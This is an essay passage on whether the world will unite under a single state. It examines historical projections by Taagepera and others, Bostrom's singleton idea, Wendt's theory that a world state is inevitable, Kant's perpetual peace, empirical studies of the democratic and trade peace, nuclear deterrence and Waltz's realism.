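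Taagepera counts polities using an "effective number" that gives more weight to large ones, whereas a plain count gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each polity's share of the world's land. If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the squares add up to about 0.33 and the effective number is about 3, which means land is about as concentrated as if three equal states held all of it. The same method works for population.

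Over five thousand years, the effective number of political units fell from close to a million to 24 when measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. Taagepera fitted a constant rate of decline to each series. He also reports earlier projections by Raoul Naroll, Louis Marano and Carneiro.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, later estimated the date when one state would be left as 3700 by area and 5000 by population. When they combined these with estimates based on the largest states, they got 4600. Another chapter of the same book, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, uses only the largest states' shares of land and population.

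| Projection | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | about 2300 |
| Marano, 1973, from the area of the largest empire | about 3500 |
| Taagepera, from the effective number by area | about 3800 |
| Taagepera, from the effective number by population | about 4300 |
| Constant rate between Carneiro's two counts | about 4350 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, combined estimate | about 4600 |
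| *How Top States Have Become Larger*, combined estimate | about 5000 |

These dates are nearly three thousand years apart, and the early ones look especially doubtful. For 193 states to become one by 2300, the number would have to halve about every 40 years. Naroll assumed in 1967 that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. Taagepera points out that someone could have assumed the same about the British Empire seventy years earlier.

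The later dates depend on the old trend continuing, which isn't obvious either. Most of the fall in Carneiro's count came from states and chiefdoms taking over independent villages. Hardly any independent villages are left, so further mergers would have to be between states, which are much better at resisting takeover.

Measured by population, political consolidation seems to have stalled long ago. The effective number of political units was already down to about 5 around AD 100. It reached that level again after 1800 but had risen to 15 by 1995. Taagepera describes the number as essentially stationary since AD 100, largely because China had such a large share of the world's population so early.

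Even the growth in area came partly from rulers claiming land where few people lived. The Mongols took over a lot of steppe, and the British Empire included the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now divided up nearly all such land outside Antarctica, so any new record for area would require one state to conquer or join with another, as Taagepera notes.

### More states and less conquest

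The United Nations started with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. Some of the newcomers already existed in 1945, but most became independent as empires broke up. Only four African countries were founding members, and 54 belong today. The Soviet Union split into fifteen states in 1991. Taagepera's effective number of political units by area also rose, from a record low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 24 in 1995.

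The number of polities has risen considerably over the past eighty years, whereas at Carneiro's average rate of decline it would have fallen by about a sixth. But eighty years is too short a period to show that the decline has ended. Between 500 BC and AD 1600, the effective number of polities by area repeatedly jumped back to nearly 1,000 when empires broke up, and the decline later resumed.

A better reason to expect a lasting change is that states have rarely conquered one another outright since the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids the use of force against any state's territory or independence. Before that, Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, Japan annexed Korea in 1910, and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936.

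North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, although each government had claimed to represent the whole country. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Most other examples involve places that few governments had recognised as independent, such as Tibet, which China took over in 1950 and 1951, and East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975.

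The rule against taking land by force may be weakening. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in 2022 it invaded Ukraine, tried to capture Kyiv, and claimed four more Ukrainian regions. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office as US president, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland.

Most governments still publicly defend the rule against conquest. In the United Nations General Assembly, 100 states voted against recognising the annexation of Crimea, and 143 condemned Russia's 2022 claims to more of Ukraine. But such votes are easy to cast, and it will matter more whether Russia keeps the land and whether other states come to treat it as Russian.

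Even if conquest returned, uniting the world by force would still be difficult. Nine states, including some of the world's largest, have nuclear weapons. A conqueror would have to overcome these states, which could do it the most harm, and trying to conquer even one of them could destroy the attacker as well.

If Carneiro and Turchin are right that war was the main force behind past mergers, a decline in war would remove that force. The historical trend would then give little support to the idea that states will unite peacefully. For war to decline and states still to unite, as Christiano forecasts, some other process would have to bring them together.

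Threats could unite states without much fighting. Carneiro notes that the Inca had a policy of trying persuasion before force, and with their army nearby, a small neighbour usually gave in. But a state that gives up its army can no longer enforce the terms on which it surrendered. This makes political union an extreme case of the commitment problem, so a state may prefer risky independence to a generous offer.

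### Giving up sovereignty by agreement

Carneiro holds that independent polities "never willingly surrender their sovereignty" and that someone has to compel them. The founding of the United States seems to contradict him. Under the confederation that the former colonies completed in 1781, each of the thirteen states expressly kept its sovereignty, and Congress could not tax people or make the states obey. A convention wrote a stronger constitution in 1787, state conventions debated it, and a new federal government began work in 1789.

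No army forced the reluctant states to join. North Carolina declined to ratify the US constitution at first, but ratified it in November 1789. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the Senate had put pressure on it by passing a bill to cut off its trade with the other states.

Carneiro could reply that the thirteen states had never been fully separate. They had belonged to one empire, fought a war under one commander and left most diplomacy to a common Congress. They also had reason to fear outsiders, since Britain still held forts on American territory. Even so, they gave up important powers by agreement, so his "never" is too strong. The example offers less hope for uniting the whole world, because humanity has no outside enemy to unite against.

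Switzerland fits Carneiro's view better. Its cantons belonged to a loose league, and in 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed their own alliance to protect their autonomy. The league's assembly ordered them to dissolve it and sent an army against them in November 1847. The war lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The constitution of 1848 then turned the league into a federal state. Most of the defeated cantons voted against it but had to join.

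Barry (2012) replies to Carneiro in *Political Integration without Warfare*. He accepts that communities usually come under one government through conquest or the threat of it, but he thinks they can unite peacefully if they share a recent ancestry, a language and beliefs, especially if they also trade, intermarry and have plenty of resources. His main example is the Iroquois League, which five peoples of what is now New York State maintained for centuries and a sixth later joined. The league is good evidence that cooperation can last, but its members did not have to submit to a common government that could overpower them.

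Barry also cites a survey of warfare in 105 societies that no outside power had pacified. On a scale of how often they fought outsiders, independent communities averaged 52% of the maximum, and communities with two or more levels of government above them averaged 71%. He uses these figures to show that independent villages were not always at war. They also show that societies with more government fought more often, as one would expect if war had helped to build those governments.

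Independent states have sometimes joined others by choice. Texas had been a republic for nine years when it joined the United States in 1845 with its voters' approval. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990 after its parliament voted to do so. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, but Syria left in 1961. In both successful cases, a smaller state joined a larger one to which it already had strong ties. It is hard to find a great power that agreed to put itself under a common government with its main rivals, as a peaceful world government would require.

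### Bostrom's reasons to expect a singleton

Bostrom starts from the same history of ever larger political units, but he also thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI could make it easier for one agency to control the world. Cryptography could make central control harder, especially as more of life moves online. A group that gained a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) could also use that lead to stop its rivals from catching up and unite the world by superior force, possibly without a long war.

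Bostrom also suggests that political units might unite by consent. If only a singleton can prevent dangerous arms races or other global coordination failures, support for one may grow as the dangers become more obvious. A terrible war might speed this up, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But these precedents also show that a catastrophe may achieve little, since the leading victors of 1945 still insisted on a veto at the United Nations after tens of millions of deaths.

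The case that a singleton will eventually exist is much stronger if singletons last. Bostrom thinks one might be permanently stable if security technology let it stop every internal challenge. Suppose a singleton has a 1% chance of forming each century. If singletons never collapse, the chance that one exists after 10,000 years is about 63%. If each has a 5% chance of collapsing per century, the world would be under one only about a sixth of the time in the long run. So someone could accept Bostrom's view of how singletons form but reject his conclusion because they expect singletons to collapse.

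### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that anarchy itself pushes states towards a world state, a far stronger claim than Bostrom's. He guesses that it will take "100–200(?) years", though he says his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Wendt uses "inevitable" in something like the sense that an animal's growth is inevitable. A kitten doesn't try to become a cat, but it will become one unless disease or death prevents it. He thinks the international system also develops towards a final form. Each arrangement of states has problems that eventually push states into another, until they reach one that doesn't undermine itself. Wars and revolutions can delay or temporarily reverse this process.

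For Wendt, a world state requires states to stop seeing one another as physical threats, to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all, and to accept binding decisions about organised violence from an authority that people regard as legitimate. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members and use national armies, and it would not need a single ruler.

Military technology is part of Wendt's mechanism. Under anarchy, states arm because they can't be sure what their neighbours intend, and each gains from having better weapons than the others. War therefore becomes more destructive. Wendt adopts the political scientist Daniel Deudney's idea that more destructive weapons require larger states. Artillery helped European monarchs defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories. Nuclear missiles now leave even the largest states unable to protect their people.

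Wendt doesn't think this danger alone will produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter each other, and they may prefer a tense peace to giving up their sovereignty. Even if everyone would be safer under a common authority, states may not trust each other enough to create one. He concludes that a world state also requires people to include foreigners in their idea of "us".

Wendt explains this change through the German philosopher Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. Recognising people here means accepting them as independent persons with rights. People all want this from others but don't always want to give it in return. A master may enjoy a slave's obedience while denying that the slave has any rights. Hegel argued that this will not satisfy the master in the end, because recognition has little value when it comes from someone he considers worthless. The slave also has a reason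 to resist, which makes the arrangement harder to maintain. Wendt admits that such inequality can last a very long time but expects it to fail eventually.

Groups also seek recognition, because a person's safety can depend on whether outsiders recognise the group. A sovereign state may treat its citizens as equals and still claim the right to kill foreigners in war. Wendt thinks individuals and groups will keep struggling for recognition until no state has this right.

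### Five stages

The first of Wendt's five stages is a system of states that treat one another as enemies and recognise no rights. If one state is much stronger than another, it conquers the weaker one. A conqueror that took the whole world would have to recognise its subjects as equals or face revolts that would break up its empire. If two states are equally strong, they eventually recognise each other because of the burden of preparing for and fighting wars. Wendt sees this as a simplified account of how European states reached the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

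In the second stage, called a society of states, governments accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars over territory or influence. As weapons improve, these wars become more destructive. Citizens also have less reason to die in them, since their state's survival is no longer at stake. Wendt expects people to press their leaders to settle disputes peacefully. Democracy might help, but he leaves open whether it is necessary.

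The third stage, world society, begins when states settle their disputes without violence. They still have no duty to defend one another, so if a revolution brought an aggressive government to power in one state, its neighbours could be left exposed. Suppose A and B are at peace, and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a dangerous neighbour on what used to be a safe border, so A has a reason to defend B. Wendt expects states that see this to survive more often than states that don't.

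Mutual defence leads to the fourth stage, collective security, in which all members protect each other but remain sovereign. Any of them can leave, rearm and again claim the right to kill foreigners. Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state "the most difficult step in the argument", since states might equally slip back into rivalry.

He thinks that memories of earlier wars would discourage them from going back. States that already defend each other would also find it hard to justify refusing to make this duty binding. Above all, he argues that people are not fully recognised if their safety depends on the goodwill of others. They need an enforceable right, which only a world state, his fifth stage, can provide.

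The great powers have the least reason to agree to unite, because they can already protect themselves and do much as they like. But Wendt argues that weaker states and groups will keep demanding recognition and will acquire more destructive weapons. Small and medium-sized states may also merge to form new rivals. As these threats grow, the great powers might decide that they would be safer under shared laws.

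Wendt treats the growth in the number of states since 1945 as progress toward a single state, though it might seem to be evidence against one. Most people in 1945 lived in empires that did not recognise them as full equals. He thinks a lasting union is possible only among peoples who have already won recognition, so empires had to break up before their former subjects could join freely. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because mergers support it directly and breakups can count as preparation for better mergers.

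### How much of Wendt's case survives

The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected that Wendt left too little room for human choice. Wendt helped found constructivism, a school of international relations that stresses how states' ideas and actions shape their interests and identities. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon argued that a constructivist can consider a world state possible but not inevitable, because people can change the structures around them and history can move in either direction.

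Wendt tried to meet this kind of objection in the original article. He wrote that people choose how they move towards a world state and remain responsible for what they do in the process, and that those who believe it is coming may bring it about sooner. But this only lets people choose how and when a world state forms, and Shannon's objection is about whether it has to form at all. Wendt offers reasons why states might want to go further than collective security, but he doesn't show that they must, and if they can keep choosing collective security for ever, a world state isn't inevitable.

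Wendt's claim that only an enforceable right provides real security also applies to the world state itself. A minority would depend on whoever controlled the state's forces to respect its rights. Wendt raises a similar problem for Hobbes, asking what would protect the soldiers and police of a new state from one another. He replies that a world state that denied equal recognition would be unstable. Even if so, that would give little protection to a minority too weak to cause instability.

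Wendt proposes testing his theory against evidence including the long decline in the number of polities, the histories of existing states and computer simulations. The decline in polities doesn't favour his explanation over Carneiro's, since conquest, which Carneiro emphasises, explains it at least as well. Wendt's theory also allows for any temporary reversal, so even a century of fragmentation would not refute it.

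Wendt guesses that a world state will form much sooner than the long-term trend suggests. Even a brief world state is highly unlikely before about 2600, according to Taagepera's extrapolation. Wendt could answer that nuclear weapons have made the past a poor guide, and he may be right. But he acknowledges that nuclear weapons also let great powers deter attacks without giving up their independence.

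An advantage of Wendt's theory over an extrapolation from past conquests is that it doesn't require war to continue until the world is united. In his later stages, states move closer together after they have stopped fighting. But if states can already live in peace and defend one another at the fourth stage, they may feel little need for the fifth.

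## Why war could end without a world government

Wendt's fourth stage, in which states protect one another but stay independent, is close to what Kant hoped for. Kant thought war would push states towards it. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he argued that every state must expect attack from the others, so it spends heavily on weapons and its people go short even in peacetime. These burdens lead states to make a few inadequate attempts at agreement. Eventually, "after devastations, revolutions, and even complete exhaustion", they form a league of nations, a step they could have reasoned their way to at the start. Kant didn't expect this soon, and he thought history so far showed very little of the path to it.

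### Kant's three articles

Kant's *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) takes the form of a treaty with three main articles. The first requires every state to be a republic, by which Kant meant a representative government where those who make the laws don't also carry them out. Citizens who have to consent to a war will think hard about it, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debts. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunts, so he can go to war almost for amusement.

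Under the second article, free states would form a federation. Its members would promise to keep the peace and protect one another's freedom, but no higher authority could force them to obey. Kant expected the federation to grow around one powerful republic. The third article gives foreigners a right to visit other countries peacefully, but not to settle there. Kant hoped that such contact would gradually bring distant peoples under common laws. He was horrified that European trading states treated a visit as a licence to conquer.

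Kant saw that every state would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world. He still preferred separate states, even with the danger of war, to a "universal monarchy" that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. People would give up their freedom without gaining a lasting peace. Modern communications weaken his point about size, but a world government that could enforce its laws everywhere might still become despotic.

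Pauline Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant rejected only a union that states were forced to join, though many readers think he rejected any world government. Forcing people who have no government to live under one gives them laws. A state already has laws, and a conqueror might destroy the rights they protect. Even a well-meaning conqueror would take away the citizens' right to decide for themselves. On this reading, Kant's ideal was still a world federation with power to enforce its laws, provided that states joined it willingly. He called the looser league a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and admitted that war could still break out under it at any time. Kant therefore supports the case for permanently separate states less than his reputation suggests.

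The German writer Friedrich Gentz attacked the league in 1800. He said states would honour such a treaty only until one of them had both the will and the power to break it, and that until then they would have been at peace without it. Kleingeld replies that a league gives states a permanent place to bring complaints and find mediators, which could prevent some wars that nobody was determined to fight. That seems right, but Gentz's objection still applies to a state that does want war. Kant has to answer that case with the first article, which is supposed to produce states that don't want war.

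### Do democracies keep the peace?

Kant expected republics to be reluctant to attack anyone. Modern researchers have mostly found that democracies rarely fight each other, a pattern they call the democratic peace, but that they are not generally less likely to fight than other states. One explanation is that democratic leaders need time to win support for a war, so when two democracies quarrel, their diplomats have longer to find a settlement. Another is that democracies expect each other to compromise, as their own parties do at home, but don't expect this of a dictatorship.

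Most of the evidence comes from dyadic studies, which treat each pair of states in each year as one observation and test which features go with conflict. Wars are so rare that these studies usually count militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) covered 1885 to 1992 and found that democracy, trade and membership of the same international organisations each made disputes less likely, and not only during the Cold War. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis) looked more closely at international organisations between 1950 and 1985 and found that pairs of states that shared more memberships had fewer disputes, even after allowing for relative power, alliances, common borders and economic growth.

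Democratic pairs might differ from other pairs in some way that researchers failed to measure. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* that such a hidden factor would have to be 47 times more common among democratic pairs than among others to explain away the peace between democracies. Results from smaller datasets are less consistent. With one measure of democracy, for example, deadly disputes in the 1980s show no relationship with democracy.

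*Triangulating War* (Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais, 2018) challenges the democratic peace in a different way. It points out that conflicts between pairs of states affect one another. For example, two democracies in conflict with the same dictatorship would weaken themselves by also fighting each other. Once the statistical model included such common enemies, the democratic peace disappeared, and pairs of democracies even seemed more prone to conflict than pairs of a democracy and a dictatorship.

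Both findings could be right about the past. Democracies have been unusually peaceful towards each other, and shared enemies may be a large part of the reason. But if so, that peace might not last in a world made up entirely of democracies, because they would have no dictatorships to unite against. The 1990s offer some reassurance, since the Western democracies stayed at peace with each other after losing their main common enemy. However, a decade is a short test, and most of them kept their old alliance.

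### Trade and alliances

Kant also expected the "spirit of commerce", which he thought incompatible with war, to spread to every nation. Fighting a trading partner means losing the trade, which makes war more costly and gives both sides more to gain from a settlement.

Lee and Pyun studied 243,225 observations of pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, according to the study's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). They found that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, especially if they were neighbours. Openness to global trade also made conflict less likely, but the effect was larger for distant countries than for neighbours. This difference makes sense, because a country with many other trading partners loses less if a war ends its trade with a neighbour.

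Peace also encourages trade, so a simple comparison would exaggerate how much trade promotes peace. Two studies that tried to separate the two effects cast doubt on whether trade reduces conflict. In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) argued that one of these studies had not properly controlled for the countries' size or power. With better controls, they found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade. *Causes of Peace*, which covers 1885 to 1992, also finds both effects. It finds that allied states were no less likely to come into conflict than unallied ones.

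In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2014) explain why alliances alone might not keep the peace. Alliances take resources to maintain, so states drop those they don't need. That leaves each state with few defenders, and some of its own allies may be able to join forces and defeat it. In their model, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable unless the allies also trade. Trade gives states a reason to keep more allies and more to lose by attacking one.

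The historical record fits this explanation. States had about 2.5 alliances each on average between 1816 and 1950, and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from about 70% to 95%. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960, though wars per country fell by only about two thirds. But many other things changed after 1945, including the arrival of nuclear weapons. Trade per person also grew by more than a third in each decade between 1881 and 1913, yet the First World War followed. Jackson and Nei reply that trade links were not yet strong enough, which may be true but is easy to argue in hindsight.

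A larger difficulty is that fewer disputes need not mean fewer wars. In *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, Choi (2024) re-examined the political scientist Chen's theory that a state avoids attacking a country if it trades with that country's military allies, because it fears losing the trade. Chen had tested this only on disputes, including deadly ones, between 1951 and 2010. Choi reproduced those results, then ran the same test on the start of interstate wars, using about 1.36 million observations. In the table, a negative estimate means that more trade with the target's allies goes with less conflict, and the ranges come from Choi's standard errors.

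| Type of conflict | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes | −0.009 | −0.017 to −0.001 |
| Deadly disputes | −0.019 | −0.035 to −0.003 |
| Wars | −0.072 | −0.160 to 0.016 |

Choi concludes that this kind of trade does not prevent war. Only one of his many further checks found a statistically significant effect, which he considers trivial. He thinks allies often value their business with the attacker more than their promises to the victim. He cites the Falklands War of 1982, but this is a poor example because the European Community banned imports from Argentina within weeks of the invasion, although Italy and Ireland declined to renew the ban in May.

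The figures support a more cautious conclusion than Choi's. The best estimate for wars is larger than the one for deadly disputes, but so few wars occurred that the true effect could be large, zero or slightly harmful. Choi also tested only one theory about trade and alliances, so his result doesn't overturn the studies of direct trade between two countries, though the estimate for direct trade in the same test was no more conclusive. His result does show that we can't assume whatever reduces border incidents will also reduce wars.

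### When war stops being an option

In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues defined a security community as a group of people who had real assurance that they would settle their disputes without fighting. Such a community can have a common government, like the United States after its civil war, or consist of separate states, like Norway and Sweden. Deutsch's group studied past cases around the North Atlantic and found that communities of separate states were somewhat easier to create and preserve than those with a common government. The members needed compatible political values, and their governments had to respond to each other's needs and be able to predict each other's behaviour.

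One sign of a security community is that its members' armies stop preparing to fight each other, which can take a long time. The United States and Canada have been at peace since 1815, when Canada was still British, but in 1921 a Canadian officer drew up a plan for a quick attack across the border, and by 1930 American planners had their own plan for invading Canada. Both plans later lapsed, though no common government existed to forbid them. The assurance that members won't fight each other can also weaken. In 2025 Trump refused to rule out force over Greenland, which threatened Denmark, an ally well inside the area that Deutsch had studied.

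John Mueller, another political scientist, thinks such changes go much further. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he compared war with duelling and slavery, which people long regarded as natural and then came to find ridiculous or disgusting. He argued that rich states had come to see war with one another in much the same way. In his view, their leaders avoid such a war because the idea of starting one never seriously occurs to them, not because they calculate that they would lose too much. If he is right, the peace would survive even if weapons became less destructive.

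The comparison with duelling leaves out the danger of giving up war before others do. A man who refused to duel in 1900 had little to fear from the few who still believed in it, but a country that gives up its army may be conquered by one that still accepts war. Mueller argues that the First World War changed attitudes to war, and he blames the Second in Europe largely on Hitler. If one leader could cause such a war despite that change, lasting peace requires war to become unthinkable in every powerful state at the same time, and to stay that way when governments change.

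### France and Germany

France and Germany, which fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, are probably the best example of enemies who stopped expecting war. After 1945, French leaders at first tried to keep Germany weak. They separated the Saar, a coal-mining region, from the rest of Germany and wanted international control of the industrial Ruhr. But by 1950 the United States and Britain wanted West German industry to recover, and France could not prevent it.

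France therefore faced the commitment problem of a rising neighbour. Germany could promise to use its steel peacefully, but a stronger Germany might later break the promise. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that a joint authority should manage both countries' coal and steel, so that neither could easily prepare for war in secret. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the authority began work in 1952. The same six states agreed in 1957 to form a common market, and their community grew into the European Union, formed in 1993.

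The coal and steel authority can't explain why France and Germany were at peace in its first years. West Germany had no army until 1955, and American, British and French troops were stationed on its territory. The United States had also promised in 1949 to defend France as a member of NATO, the Western military alliance. This promise protected France against Germany as well as the Soviet Union, which made German recovery much less frightening. The six governments planned a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. West Germany rearmed inside NATO instead, after promising not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

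American protection and a common enemy were not enough by themselves to make countries trust each other. Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952 and had both, but they never came to trust each other as France and Germany did. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there that the Greek government had backed. Choi describes a 1986 clash on the Greek-Turkish border that killed three soldiers. France and Germany kept growing closer even after the Soviet Union collapsed and most American troops left Germany. They adopted a common currency in 1999, and neither began to arm against the other when Germany reunited and became much larger than France.

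The most likely explanation is that American power and Soviet pressure started the process, while shared institutions, trade and democracy helped it last. Because American forces never left completely, the case can't show how two rivals would manage without a protector, but it does show that states can accept a great deal of common law without a common army. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008) notes that the European Union leaves defence to its members and could not stop Britain from taking part in the Iraq war. The Union is therefore far more than Kant's league but still not a strong government.

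### Peace through fear

Nuclear deterrence is the main rival to Mueller's explanation of peace between the great powers. If each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, neither can hope to gain from an all-out war, however much they disagree about who would do better in the fighting. The two explanations are hard to separate because nuclear weapons appeared just as the most destructive war in history ended. Mueller thinks memories of that war would have been enough to keep the Soviet Union and the United States from fighting, but this can't be tested.

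Deterrence seems to make nuclear powers careful, but it doesn't always keep them from fighting. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year. They kept it limited, probably in part for fear of nuclear war. But a government may also start a limited war because it expects that fear to restrain its enemy. Jackson and Nei add that nuclear weapons alone don't explain the pattern since 1945. In their model, states could be at peace without alliances if every country had nuclear weapons. But few countries have them, and alliances have multiplied.

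Daniel Deudney wants states to escape this danger by restraining one another. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he used the example of the United States before 1861, where the states kept their own militias and the central government had only a small army. He thought the members of this union had restrained one another without creating a ruler who could dominate them all, which made it different from both ordinary anarchy and ordinary hierarchy. States could restrain one another in a similar way through controls that make nuclear weapons difficult for anyone to use quickly.

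Craig counts Deudney as a supporter of world government, with some reason, since Deudney calls for a world republic, though a small and decentralised one. Milder forms of mutual restraint are possible in a world of separate states, but they have not always lasted. The American union broke down in civil war, and the treaty that had eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

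### What villages can teach states

Some groups have followed shared rules for generations without a central enforcer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) from people who share resources such as pastures, forests and irrigation water. Each user gains by taking a little more, so many economists had expected users to ruin the resource unless a government took charge of it or divided it into private property.

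At Alanya in Turkey, fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they worked out a list of fishing sites, spaced so that one boat's nets wouldn't block the fish from the next. Each September they draw lots for starting sites. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. Cheating is easy to detect, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early and notice anyone who has taken it. The others support him, since they will want the same protection when their turn comes.

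Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to share several features. The users know who belongs to the group and help make the rules. They, or people answerable to them, watch for cheating. A first offence usually brings a light penalty, and repeat offences bring heavier ones. Users can settle disputes without much trouble or expense, and outside governments leave them free to organise themselves.

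States have copied parts of this method. They inspect each other's weapons, and trade agreements allow a country to respond to a violation with limited tariffs. The method works best when a single act of cheating does little harm and the same parties will meet again. A fisher at Alanya who takes another man's site gains only one day's catch, but a state that secretly builds a decisive weapon might be able to conquer the states that were supposed to punish it. A light penalty for a first offence would then come too late.

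The fishers also lived under a state. They left copies of their agreement with the mayor and the local police, and none of them could raise an army. Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can govern a shared resource without a ruler managing it, but weaker evidence that they can do so when nobody limits violence. Her work gives more hope for agreements on fishing, trade or pollution than for an agreement to stop a sudden race to build a new weapon.

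### A small risk every year

The strongest objection to relying on separate states is that they may keep the peace for a long time and then fail once, catastrophically. Craig writes that a nuclear war could start through a false warning, a leader who panics, a third country that provokes a response, or two governments that both refuse to back down. He quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who complained that deterrence would have to last until the death of the sun.

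If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is only about 37%. If the yearly risk instead started there and halved every century, the chance of never having such a war would be about 82%. So separate states have to keep reducing the danger, though they don't have to remove it all at once. Deterrence seems unlikely to do this by itself, because it needs the threat to remain believable. Security communities might do it, since France has had nuclear weapons since 1960 and hardly any Germans worry that it will use them on Germany. It would be difficult to bring about the same change between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and China, because neither pair has a stronger protector to reassure both sides.

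Defenders of separate states can reply that a world government would carry its own risks. Craig points out that its rulers would lose a common excuse for repression because they would have no foreign enemies. But their victims would also have nowhere to flee. If such a government had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny or falling into civil war, it would more likely than not do so within a thousand years.

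## Why competition between states might never end

A group of states can stay at peace for as long as its members trust one another, but Kenneth Waltz thought a world of separate states could never guarantee that trust. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states become rivals, whatever their rulers are like, because no higher authority protects them as the police protect citizens. Each state must therefore be prepared to defend itself, as lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

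States can find it hard to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. Suppose a trade deal would make state A richer by 10 and state B richer by 30. A might still refuse, because B could spend its larger gain on weapons. States also avoid relying on foreigners for things they would need in a war, such as fuel or steel.

Waltz also thought that states would suffer if they failed to adapt. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other large continental European powers and Japan copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. Their rulers might all have preferred that no state plan wars this way, but any state that didn't would have been in danger once its rivals did.

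When the Cold War ended, some scholars thought that democracy, trade and international institutions had made this theory obsolete. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz accepted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed, but he denied that they had changed. He argued that even if every state became a democracy, there would still be no authority above them to stop one from attacking another.

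States that neglect their defences seem to run less risk than they used to, because outright conquest has been rare since 1945. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. Waltz could reply that armed states have protected it. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the United States sold the Costa Rican government four fighter planes for a dollar each. Still, his argument shows only that the danger of war can't disappear under anarchy, so wars could become very rare even if he is right.

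### A change that nobody chose

Assadi applies similar reasoning to anything that gives one group an advantage over another. He is worried about competition that nobody designed and nobody can stop, though the evolutionary future it leads to need not be bad. Competition under rules that somebody set up for a purpose, as when firms compete for customers or politicians for votes, counts as a choice instead. So does a compromise that leaves everyone a little disappointed.

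Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers. When the two groups fight over land, the farmers outnumber the foragers ten to one. The foragers can move away, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years, this turned nearly all of humanity into farmers, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it for humanity. Foragers who foresaw the result had no way to get everyone else to give up farming.

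Assadi calls this only a plausible reading of the genetic evidence. DNA from ancient skeletons has since confirmed that farmers moved into Europe and largely replaced the people already there, but it can't show how much of this was due to fighting and how much to farmers having more children. The example works either way, because foragers who preferred their old life were still largely replaced.

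People in rich countries may doubt that competition leaves so little choice, because their governments do many things that seem to bring no advantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. Assadi thinks this freedom could be temporary. Income per person can't grow for ever if the wealth people can get from fixed resources is limited, and population growth might then push it back towards subsistence. Technology also now changes conditions too quickly for any set of institutions to drive out the others. If it one day stopped improving, the most competitive institutions would have time to do so.

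### Three ways to stop it

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong coordination among independent states could do the same by agreement. A strong advantage of defence over attack could let each group ignore its rivals. He can't see how competition could be stopped without at least one of them.

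For the second, he points to the campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them and later phased them out almost everywhere, without a world government to force them. But industry found substitutes, and a country that kept using CFCs gained little, unlike one that secretly builds a decisive weapon.

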